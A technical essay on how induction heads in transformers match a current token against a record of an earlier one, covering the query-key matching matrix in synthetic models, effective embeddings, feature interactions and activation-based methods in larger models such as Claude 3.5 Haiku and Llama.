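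The proof covers a much simpler case than the experiments. It assumes one trigger, uniform character frequencies and a loss only at the trigger's second appearance. It also assumes that the second layer's keys contain only what the first head wrote, which removes the direct-path matrix D. Its crude bound on the leftover terms is negligible only if the vocabulary is much larger than the square of the sequence length. In the experiments, the vocabulary was 65 and the square of the length was 65,536. The freezing experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the backward order in the trained model.

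Bietti and colleagues found much the same recall curves when they made the model less artificial by training all the parameters, including the embeddings, and adding layer normalisation and a nonlinear MLP layer. In a version with four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, but several second-layer heads shared the induction, so the M of any one of them need not contain the full diagonal.

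The data also affected the diagonal. Recall for the second-layer key matrix was better when the outputs were uniformly random than when they followed bigram frequencies. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer already predicts likely outputs, so the induction head has less to learn from. They also saw a slight drop in recall late in training for some matrices, possibly because the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output.

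### Reading every block at once

Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer model on an even simpler task and displayed all of its weights in terms of tokens and positions. Each training sequence contains eight item-label pairs, made of 16 different tokens from a vocabulary of 32, followed by a repeat of one of the items. The model must give that item's label. The 17 tokens start at a random place among 32 positions, and the repeated item can come from any of the eight pairs, so the model can't solve the task by relying on a fixed distance or position. Each layer has one head, and both the head and the residual stream have 2,048 dimensions. Training took 300 steps of 512 sequences each.

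In each matrix, a single block stands out:

| Part of the model | Dominant block | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First head's scores | Position against position | One step off the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before |
| Second head's scores | Current token against copied token (M) | Diagonal |
| Output layer | Token copied by the second head against predicted token | Diagonal |

The other blocks contain almost only noise, which Muşat and colleagues attribute to the random starting weights and the sampling of training data. This is the most direct view of M in any of these models because the competing terms appear beside it, including D, whose block has no strong diagonal. The model adds position vectors to its residual stream, so it could have learned induction by passing a position, but it learned K-composition instead.

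### Why nineteen numbers are enough

The same paper includes a theorem about why the weights become so simple. Muşat and colleagues prove it for a modified model, in which items and labels are vectors of length $d$ instead of tokens. Each head merges its query and key weights into one matrix and has no value or output matrix. Each layer places its output next to its input instead of adding the two, so different kinds of information never overlap. A label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped, and the repeated item at the end has no position vector.

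This model has $28d^2$ parameters, or 28,672 if $d$ is 32. By the theorem, 19 numbers are enough to describe them at any point in training, whatever $d$ and the number of pairs are. Every block of every weight matrix is zero, a multiple of the identity, or a combination of the identity and the swap of halves. Three of the numbers belong to the first head, twelve to the second head and four to the output layer. Four of the second head's numbers give the strengths of token comparisons (D, M, and the two kinds in which the query uses a copied token), and the other eight involve position.

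The theorem has three assumptions:

1. All weights start at exactly zero.
2. Each step uses the average gradient over all possible data instead of a sample.
3. Rotating all the items, all the labels or all the position vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

The data distribution stays the same under any rotation or reflection $E$. Let $G$ be the average gradient for the block that compares the current item with a copied item. Applying $E$ to the data turns $G$ into $E G E^\top$, but the average gradient can't change because the distribution hasn't, so $G = E G E^\top$ for every $E$. If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, every off-diagonal entry of $G$ in that row and column changes sign, so these entries must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, it swaps two diagonal entries, so they must be equal. $G$ is therefore a multiple of the identity. Since the block's weights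 start at zero and every update is a multiple of the identity, the block remains one throughout training.

If $\beta$ is the number for this block, M's score between a current item $a$ and a record of $b$ is $\beta\, a^\top b$. If the items have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, M is exactly $\beta$ times the identity. However, the theorem doesn't fix the size or sign of $\beta$, and it allows the other 18 numbers to grow too.

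In the actual runs, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to its item in the first layer, one is $\beta$, and one makes the output layer return what the second head copied. Together they form an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. Muşat and colleagues then repeated the training with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The three grew in much the same way, but slightly faster, so in this task the diagonal of M does not need D or any positional term in order to grow.

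They also proved the order in which the three numbers pass $1/2$, assuming that only these numbers can change, that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. The output number passes $1/2$ first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs $N$. $\beta$ is next, followed by the first head's number, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Bietti and colleagues found the same backward order. The matching signal builds up slowly because an untrained first head gives the right item a weight of only about $1/(2N)$, and an untrained second head spreads its attention just as thinly.

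However, a value of $1/2$ is very low. With 16 pairs and all three numbers at $1/2$, the formulas in the proof imply that the correct label gets 3.2% of the second head's attention, compared with 3.1% if attention were spread evenly. The theorem therefore tells us when the growth starts, not when the induction head starts working. Muşat and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for the two attention numbers in their experiments to make the gap between them easier to see.

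### What replaces the diagonal in other tasks

Other small models perform a similar match with a different pair of vectors. In such cases, M itself can miss the mechanism entirely.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, where either number could be a variable defined earlier. A typical problem is "c 1, b 17, a 42, + b 19 =", with the answer 36. The task has 12 variables. Each layer of the model has one head with 128 dimensions, and only the second layer has an MLP. The model reached over 98% accuracy on all types of problem, and over 99% on tests using only number pairs or variable positions it had not seen in training.

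The first head copies each variable into the number after it, so the 17 above holds a copy of b. The same head copies the two operands, b and 19, into the equals sign. The second head then compares the copied b in the query with the copied b in the key at 17. The matrix for this comparison therefore has the first head's OV matrix on both sides, like the one that replaced M in the masked diffusion models.

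The current token is always an equals sign, so M would have only one relevant row, the same for every problem. Exoo and colleagues found a strong diagonal in the 12 × 12 block for the variables, where each variable scored highest with itself. A diagonal for numbers is unnecessary because the model never looks them up by name.

The first head isn't a pure previous-token head either. Its attention to the preceding variable comes from several weaker preferences. Attention scores are higher for variables of any kind when the head attends from a number or from a position in the definitions part of the sequence. The purely positional scores are generally higher for later positions. The preceding position scores highest only among positions where a variable could legally appear, so the head might well attend elsewhere on ordinary text.

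Exoo and colleagues also tracked how the diagonal formed during training. By step 5,300 the model could already add plain numbers, but the variable block was only weakly diagonal, and on problems with one variable the equals sign attended only to the plain number. A hundred steps later the block was strongly diagonal, the equals sign attended to both operands, and accuracy on problems with variables had jumped. Both heads changed together, so we can't tell from the timing how much the diagonal contributed by itself.

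A second improvement, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, came mainly from fixing one failure. The training data had no examples with b as the second operand. When b appeared there, the equals sign attended to it less in the first layer than to other variables, so little information about b reached the query and the second head missed the right number. In a second training run, the problem occurred when k was the first operand instead.

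Exoo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this model, one gradient step produces the diagonal once addition and the first head are in place. The same step also adds a general attraction from the last position to any number that carries a variable's record. This attraction is equal for all the defined numbers, so it helps the head find the definitions but not choose the right one. The proof assumes that there are many more numbers than variables, and that the sequence is much longer than the number of variables. The trained model had 59 numbers and 12 variables, but only 16 positions.

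The match takes another form in a model that searches trees. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-layer transformer that is given the edges of a 16-node tree, a goal and the root, and must write out the path from root to goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of new trees. The second layer's head attends to the edge that ends at the goal and copies the node where that edge starts. Later layers repeat this step, each moving one level up the tree.

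An induction head goes from A to B after seeing "A B", whereas this head goes from B back to A. The first layer copies A into B's position, as usual, but the second head uses that record as content to copy, not as a key to match. It also needs to know the goal, which the first layer copies into the final position. The comparison is therefore between the goal copied into the query and the token for the node where an edge ends:

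$$\big( W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E + \text{MLP}( W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E ) \big)^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_E .$$

Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as K-composition, but the formula has the copied token on the query side, which makes it Q-composition in Elhage and colleagues' terms. The vocabulary has two tokens for each node, one for the start of an edge and one for the end. A match between a node's two tokens lies off the diagonal of the full matrix, so the plot shows the block that pairs start tokens with end tokens. A top-1 fraction over the whole vocabulary could be zero even if every match were correct.

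The MLP term is approximate because the formula gives the MLP only the copied token, while the real MLP is nonlinear and receives the entire residual stream. For layers after the second, Brinkmann and colleagues considered this kind of analysis intractable and relied on interventions. They replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to find. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This supports their account of what the later heads find, but it doesn't show which weights perform the match.

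| Model | Query contains | Key contains | Where the diagonal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Current token | Copied token | M, weaker for rare characters |
| Muşat and colleagues | Current token | Copied token | M, all 32 tokens |
| Exoo and colleagues | Copied variable | Copied variable | Block for the 12 variables |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Copied goal | Node where the edge ends | Block pairing each node's two tokens |

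### Why is the diagonal cleaner in synthetic models?

In the synthetic models, the diagonal is clearly visible in a plot of the whole matrix. For the text model of Elhage and colleagues, the published evidence for matching is one eigenvalue statistic per head, so we can't directly compare the two kinds of model from these results. But there are several reasons to expect M to be messier in a text model.

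The simplest is that a small model can have more dimensions per token. A 65 × 65 matrix that passes through 128 dimensions can have full rank and so can equal the identity, but a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix that passes through 64 dimensions has rank at most 64 and cannot. The table shows how similar a token's closest competitor would be to it if every token had a random direction in the head's space.

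| Model | Tokens to tell apart | Head dimensions | Cosine with the closest other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | 32 | 2,048 | 0.05 |
| Exoo and colleagues | 12 | 128 | 0.14 |
| Bietti and colleagues | 65 | 128 | 0.2 |
| Text model with typical heads | 50,000 | 64 | 0.5 |

Random synthetic tokens are also interchangeable. Muşat and colleagues derive a multiple of the identity from this symmetry in their theorem. Text breaks the symmetry because words differ in frequency, and " cat" is more like "Cat" than like "the". Bietti and colleagues break it slightly by using real letter frequencies in their data, and their diagonal is already uneven.

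Heads in synthetic models have fewer other tasks. Muşat and colleagues computed the loss only on the prediction after the repeated item, so the second head needed no other pattern. In a text model, every token counts towards the loss, and an induction head may also do other work, like the head in an earlier example that attended to names likely to recur. Such preferences can add columns of high values to M or strong terms to D.

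Finally, in synthetic data a match always predicts the next token correctly, because a trigger has only one output within a sequence. In text, the word that followed "the" last time is a poor guess for what follows the next "the", but once a rare surname has appeared, its first half is very likely to be followed by the same second half. Text training might therefore favour weak diagonal entries for the most common words and strong ones for rarer tokens, the reverse of the pattern Bietti and colleagues found for letters. Plotting each token's row margin against its frequency would be an easy check.

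## Does the reading still work in larger models?

Larger language models still contain heads that match the current token against a record of an earlier one, but M as defined so far often describes the match poorly. By the time an induction head reads a token, MLP layers and other heads have usually changed the token's vector. The record may also come from several previous-token heads, and some induction heads in later layers match sounds or meanings instead of identical tokens.

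The basic mechanism survives the addition of MLP layers. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on English text, then rebuilt its induction circuit by hand in a randomly initialised model. Each hand-built induction head compares the current token with a record of the previous token and gives a match an average score of 12. Before any training, these heads put 74% to 81% of their attention on the right token in repeated random text. After 30 million words of training, the model with the hand-built circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model without it. A model that started with all the trained layers reached 70.9, so the circuit was enough to reproduce the full benefit of starting with trained layers.

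### What does a later head read?

Raw embeddings are the right input for a first-layer head, because nothing has changed them yet. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses them to study first-layer attention from the weights alone. When the current token is "iens", the earlier token with the highest score in two of the heads is " sap", and this large off-diagonal entry helps the model put the split word "sapiens" back together.

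Deeper in the model, the raw embedding can be a tiny part of the residual stream. In Fittschen and colleagues' trained model, three first-layer heads attend almost only to their own position and write a transformed copy of the current token. Their combined output has a norm of 24, compared with 0.75 for the embedding, and the first MLP layer then adds a vector of norm 65. A matrix built from $W_E$ therefore describes only a small part of what a later head reads, unless that head reads the embedding's original directions unusually strongly.

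They also traced the sources of the query and key in one sixth-layer induction head. Two previous-token heads supplied 53% and 35% of the key, and removing both cut the induction head's attention to the correct token from 0.70 to 0.01. This is K-composition much as in the two-layer models. The query was less familiar, with 51% coming through the first MLP layer and 18% through one of the three first-layer heads.

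An intervention suggests that much of the current token's identity bypasses the MLP layer. Replacing the MLP layer's output with its average, the same vector at every position, left the induction head's attention at 0.80, whereas removing the first layer's attention cut it to 0.22. Previous-token heads use the constant vector to attend by position alone. A component can therefore supply half of a query without supplying much of what the query matches on.

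### Replacing $W_E$ with an effective embedding

The simplest repair keeps the chain of matrices and changes the vectors at its ends. *Copy Suppression* defines a token's effective embedding as the output of the first MLP layer when attention is switched off, so that it depends on that token alone. If $E$ has one such column per token, the new matrix is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, E .$$

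The MLP layer is nonlinear, but we only have to apply it once to each token in the vocabulary, which gives a fixed table of vectors. $M_{\text{eff}}$ therefore still has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, and we can calculate ranks, margins and eigenvalues as before. If the previous-token head is in the first layer of a model like GPT-2, it reads the token embeddings before the MLP layer acts on them, so $E$ belongs only on the left of the chain and $W_E$ stays on the right.

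The case for this change is strong in GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* deleted the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP layer and measured the loss on 3,000 documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers hardly depend on $W_E$ directly. One possible reason is that the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may lead the first MLP layer to produce a separate vector for each token that later layers use as input.

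There seems to be no published comparison of an induction head's diagonal with and without the effective embedding $E$. The closest figures are for the head studied in *Copy Suppression*, which attends to earlier copies of a token that the model is about to predict. With $W_E$ (also this model's unembedding) for the query and $E$ for the key, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, a far higher share than in the control with $E$ for both. For heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, however, the diagonal ranked much better when the query used $E$.

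The right vectors therefore depend on what each side of a head reads, and a weak diagonal may only mean that we used the wrong vectors. Trying several combinations is fairly safe when the result is as strong as 95.72%, because luck would not produce a result that high.

Results from other models don't suggest a general rule. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) applies the first MLP layer, and the normalisation before it, to the embeddings of Pythia, GPT-2, Phi-2 and the smaller Llama 3.1 models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, leaving this step out worked better. For the Llama models, the paper's copying test also accepts the top three tokens instead of only the top one, because their larger vocabularies have more tokens for the same word. A top-1 fraction could therefore fall as vocabularies grow, even if heads matched words equally well.

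### How faithful is the effective embedding?

Even when $M_{\text{eff}}$ has a good diagonal, the head may not read those vectors on real text. *Copy Suppression* tested this where the head it studied was most useful, keeping only the component of each important key input along the token's effective embedding. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change and fell by a median of 0.09.

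Running the model up to the head while letting each position attend only to itself and the start token gave a better approximation, with a median drop of 0.06. This version also keeps the output of heads that attend to their own position, which carried much of the signal in Fittschen and colleagues' model. It needs one two-token run for each token in the vocabulary, or about 100,000 positions in total, which is very little computation for a modern graphics card.

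Neither version accounts for what happens to the record after the previous-token head writes it. At B, later MLP layers receive both B's vector and the record of A, and their output can depend on the combination, so no fixed product of matrices describes this step. We could run the model on short texts of the form "start A B", with 20 random choices of B for each A, and average the induction head's keys at B. That would take a million runs of three tokens each, which is a modest amount of computation. The average would leave out any effect that depends on a particular pair of A and B.

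### When several heads supply the record

Larger models also tend to have more previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* identified eight in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE 1B-7B, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Removing them cut OLMoE's accuracy on repeated sequences from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing a matched set of random heads also cut it, to 1.3%. The evidence linking these heads specifically to induction is therefore weaker for OLMoE than for the other two models, where removing random heads did not reduce accuracy.

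If head $h$ puts an average weight of $\alpha_h$ on the previous token, the contributions of all these heads add up to

$$M_{\text{sum}} = E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \Big( \sum_h \alpha_h W_{OV}^h \Big) E .$$

Olsson and colleagues used the same weighting for their trace. The sum still has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because every term passes through the same key weights. If the heads are in different layers, each needs the version of $E$ that matches its input.

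The sum can have a dominant diagonal even when none of its parts does. Suppose one head records which animal the previous token named, and another records whether it was singular or plural. For the current token "cats", the first head's matrix gives "cats" and "cat" a score of 3 each, and the second gives "cats" and "dogs" 3 each. "Cats" ties with another token in each matrix, but in the sum it scores 6 and the other two score 3.

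*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports weak signs of such a division in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Most heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens to some degree. The parts of the residual stream that these heads read overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Heads that read different parts can together pass on more information about the previous token than one head could.

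### Replacing tokens with features

A more thorough repair gives up the vocabulary as the set of things to match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the text on which it is active. If $v_f$ is the vector of feature $f$ and $a_f(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, then

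$$x_i = \sum_f a_f(i)\, v_f + b + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed bias vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part of $x_i$ that the dictionary misses. Substituting this into the attention score on both sides gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = {} & \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK} v_g \\
& + \sum_f a_f(i)\; v_f^\top W_{QK} b \;+\; \sum_g a_g(j)\; b^\top W_{QK} v_g \;+\; b^\top W_{QK} b \\
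& + \varepsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; (x_i - \varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line pairs every active feature at the destination with every active feature at the source. The second line contains the bias terms, and the third contains everything that involves an error. Without rotary embeddings or layer normalisation, two of the bias terms are the same for every source, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining term, $b^\top W_{QK} v_g$, makes the head prefer certain source features whatever the current token is, much like a column of high values in M.

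The token matrices are a special case. Take a two-layer attention-only model whose only first-layer head attends exactly one position back. After the first position, two features are active at every position, each with strength 1. One is "the current token is $a$", with vector $W_E t_a$, where $t_a$ is the one-hot vector for token $a$. The other is "the previous token is $b$", with vector $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_b$. There is no bias and no error. If we put all these vectors side by side as $V = [\, W_E \;\; W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E \,]$, the feature interactions are

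$$
V^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, V = \begin{pmatrix} D & M \\ N & R \end{pmatrix} .
$$

M is the block that pairs "the current token is $a$" in the query with "the previous token is $b$" in the key. The other three blocks are the D, N and R matrices from the full expansion of the score.

In a larger model, nobody can write down the features from the weights, so researchers must learn them from activations. This makes the method more flexible, since a learned feature can stand for a sound or a kind of person as easily as for a token, but the result then depends on the quality of the dictionary of learned features. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace some of their examples because error terms obscured the inputs. Their method also explains the score of only one source at a time, whereas attention depends on how that score compares with all the others.

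### From identical tokens to looser matches

Kamath and colleagues applied the expansion to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". An induction head as described so far would match the second "Aunt" with a record, stored at "Sally", that the previous token was "Aunt". The heads involved did attend to "Sally", but the main interactions the researchers found were a search for any name and a search for names of aunts or uncles.

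To test this, they removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

The step that writes the record also differed from the simple reading of M, which assumes a purely positional head. The heads that moved "Aunt" to "Sally" did so mainly because a first name in the query matched a title in the key, though they may also use position, which Kamath and colleagues did not examine. Changing a token could therefore change both the record and whether the head writes it.

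A literal match appeared in a longer example, where the model continued "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" in the query interacted with "token after Mary" in the key, which corresponds to a diagonal entry of M. Query and key features for names of aunts and uncles also interacted with each other. The cross terms were weak, so the score behaved like a sum of at least two independent matches, one literal and one by category, and M would contain only the literal one.

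*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of the same model on ordinary text and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. Some of the looser heads matched words across languages, and others matched antonyms or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". One matched the first item of one list with the first item of another.

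The main example is a head that responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The strongest interaction was between an "ea" sound at the end of a line in the query and a newline after an "ee" sound in the key. The head then copied the line break exactly as a literal induction head would, so only the matching was loose.

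For a head of this kind, M would probably have blocks of high values for groups of rhyming words. The diagonal entries would be high because each word rhymes with itself, but no higher than the others in the same block. The eigenvalue statistic could be close to 1 while the top-1 fraction was near zero, as with the singular and plural groups earlier. A head that matches antonyms or translations would have its largest entries off the diagonal.

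The record can also come from much further back than the previous token. Another head in *HeadVis* attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a". The later head responds to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition, but neither the "a" nor the token before it would explain the attention.

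Eigenvalues can still be useful where individual tokens are not. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend from a colour to an object when the two fit, such as "yellow" and "banana", and others that do so when they don't fit. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix tended to be positive for the first kind and negative for the second, a pattern that doesn't require any token to match itself.

Open models also show a division between literal and looser copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares heads that copy tokens with heads that copy concepts in Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Concept-copying heads tend to attend to the last token of a multi-token word, whereas an ordinary induction head attends to the next token. In a three-token word, the last token is two positions after the one that records the previous word, so M alone would give the wrong position. A few heads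 in each model seem to copy both tokens and concepts.

Another group of heads carries "function vectors", which summarise a task the model has seen in a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the top 2% of these heads with the top 2% of induction heads in twelve models. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The function-vector heads were slightly deeper in the network. But most of them had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, so a high induction score alone does not show that a head's main role is literal matching.

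### Finding the matching directions without a vocabulary

Some methods search for the directions through which a query and a key interact, without assuming in advance that the match is between tokens. Merullo and colleagues made an early attempt that needed only the weights of two heads, but they found no narrow channel between a previous-token head and an induction head. Song and colleagues later proposed that many heads in large models share a subspace, which lets later heads read what earlier ones write. If so, one subspace might serve many pairs of heads, but that alone would not imply that equal tokens match.

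Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use activations instead. For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches it in some chosen respect and a key $k^-$ that does not, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[ q\, (k^+)^\top \big] - \mathbb{E}\big[ q\, (k^-)^\top \big] .$$

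The top singular vectors of this $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix are the directions along which queries and keys match. The size of the matching subspace is the number of these directions needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared norm.

They applied this to heads other than induction heads, but for induction it has a close connection to M. Let $k^+$ be the key at B after A, and $k^-$ the key at B after a random token. In the simple two-layer model, B's own contribution is the same in both and cancels. If A is equally likely to be any of the $n$ tokens in the vocabulary, the result is

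$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{n}\, Q\, \big( K - \bar k\, \mathbf{1}^\top \big)^\top ,$$

where $M = Q^\top K$ as before, $\bar k$ is the average column of $K$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Apart from the factor $1/n$, this is the transpose of the small matrix $KQ^\top$ from which we calculated M's eigenvalues, after subtracting the average key. The eigenvalue statistic is therefore the same as for the centred M. The trace of $\Delta C$ is the average amount by which a match raises the score, before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

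In a full model, we can record the queries and keys on real runs and calculate the same quantity. The result includes the effects of MLP layers and of every head that contributes to the record. In a rotary model, we would also have to repeat the calculation at several distances.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that find which box contains an object, using texts with nine objects in nine boxes. The part of the match that depended on the object's identity usually took up nine or ten dimensions, and the part that depended on its place in the list took up two or three. Swapping two boxes' keys within both subspaces moved most of the attention from one box to the other, but swapping them within random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

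Some of the score remained unexplained, and the method can only find what the chosen pairs of keys test for. In a small model whose true features were known, the method found the right number of dimensions only if the head had enough room to keep the features apart.

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid choosing the features in advance. Braun and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. If the query weights are $\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$ and the key weights are $\sum_{c'} u'_{c'} v'^{\,\top}_{c'}$, each pair of pieces adds

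$$\big( u_c^\top u'_{c'} \big)\; \big( E^\top v_c \big) \big( v'^{\,\top}_{c'}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, E \big)$$

to $M_{\text{eff}}$. This is a rank-1 matrix, so matching a whole vocabulary token by token needs many such pairs.

In their four-layer model, one pair of pieces accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads in the second layer. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate. This is good evidence that a "previous-token head" is partly an artefact of dividing the layer into heads. The decomposition as a whole was less complete, since with only the pieces it marked as important on each input, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.

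Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link each piece to a feature of the residual stream. This requires training on activations as well as weights. In one induction head of GPT-2 Small, they found a query piece that is active on names and a key piece that is active on tokens after names. Removing this pair suppressed the induction pattern. But they did not find a piece for "token after John", which the literal account seems to require.

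Coarse matches like this one could still add up to an exact match. Sixteen yes-or-no properties are enough to give each of 50,000 tokens a different combination. Suppose each property adds 1 to the score if the current token and the recorded token agree on it, and subtracts 1 if they differ. A token then scores 16 with itself and at most 14 with any other, so the top-1 fraction is 100%, although no single property identifies a token. With one property removed, some tokens would score as high with another token as with themselves. It is an open question whether GPT-2 Small's induction heads work this way, but if they do, that would explain how the matrix can have a token-level diagonal when none of its parts identifies individual tokens.

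Cao and colleagues also tested the method of Braun and colleagues on larger models. They asked a language model to pick out the one example in five that did not belong with a piece, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With Braun and colleagues' method, the language model was right 20% of the time on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen 3 8B, compared with 62% and 57% with Cao and colleagues' method. They tested one matrix per model, and neither was a query or key matrix, so it is unclear how well either method would handle matching in models of that size.

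### Weights or activations?

Reading the weights covers every pair of tokens at once, including rare ones that a test text would probably miss. *Copy Suppression* checks how well such a reading matches one head's behavior on real text. Based on the head's output weights, 84.70% of tokens would be among the ten it suppresses most when it attends to them. On real text, this happened in a similar share of the cases where the head attended strongly, 78.24%.

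On the matching side, keeping the head's output only from the source tokens that the model most expected next preserved 95.2% of its effect, so the token-level account picked out the right sources. But recalculating the attention from the unembedding directions alone recovered only 25% of the effect. The matrix with a 95.72% top-1 fraction was therefore much better for identifying which tokens the head attends to than for predicting how much attention it gives them. An induction head could behave differently, since its query starts from a token that is present rather than from a prediction.

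Activations include everything the model does on a given text, but studying them one text at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many inputs. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" that begins it. The feature interactions on individual examples suggested that this applied to all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A matrix with a row for every three-digit ending could have shown the cut-off directly, if the vectors used to compute it were close to what the head reads.

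The two approaches also overlap in practice. Braun and colleagues measure how strongly two pieces of the weights interact in general, but they need activations to decide whether the interaction usually raises or lowers attention. The effective embedding also needs partial runs of the model to include heads that attend to their own position.

For a large model, I would use $M_{\text{eff}}$ to make predictions and test them on text. I would calculate the row margin for every token, choose some tokens with large margins and some with negative ones, and plant repeats of each in random text at varied distances. If $M_{\text{eff}}$ describes the head well, attention to the matched source should be clearly higher for the large-margin tokens, and replacing the record in the keys alone should remove most of the difference. If attention is similar for both groups, the vectors in $E$ are probably wrong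 for that head, or its attention depends mainly on something other than the identity of the previous token.
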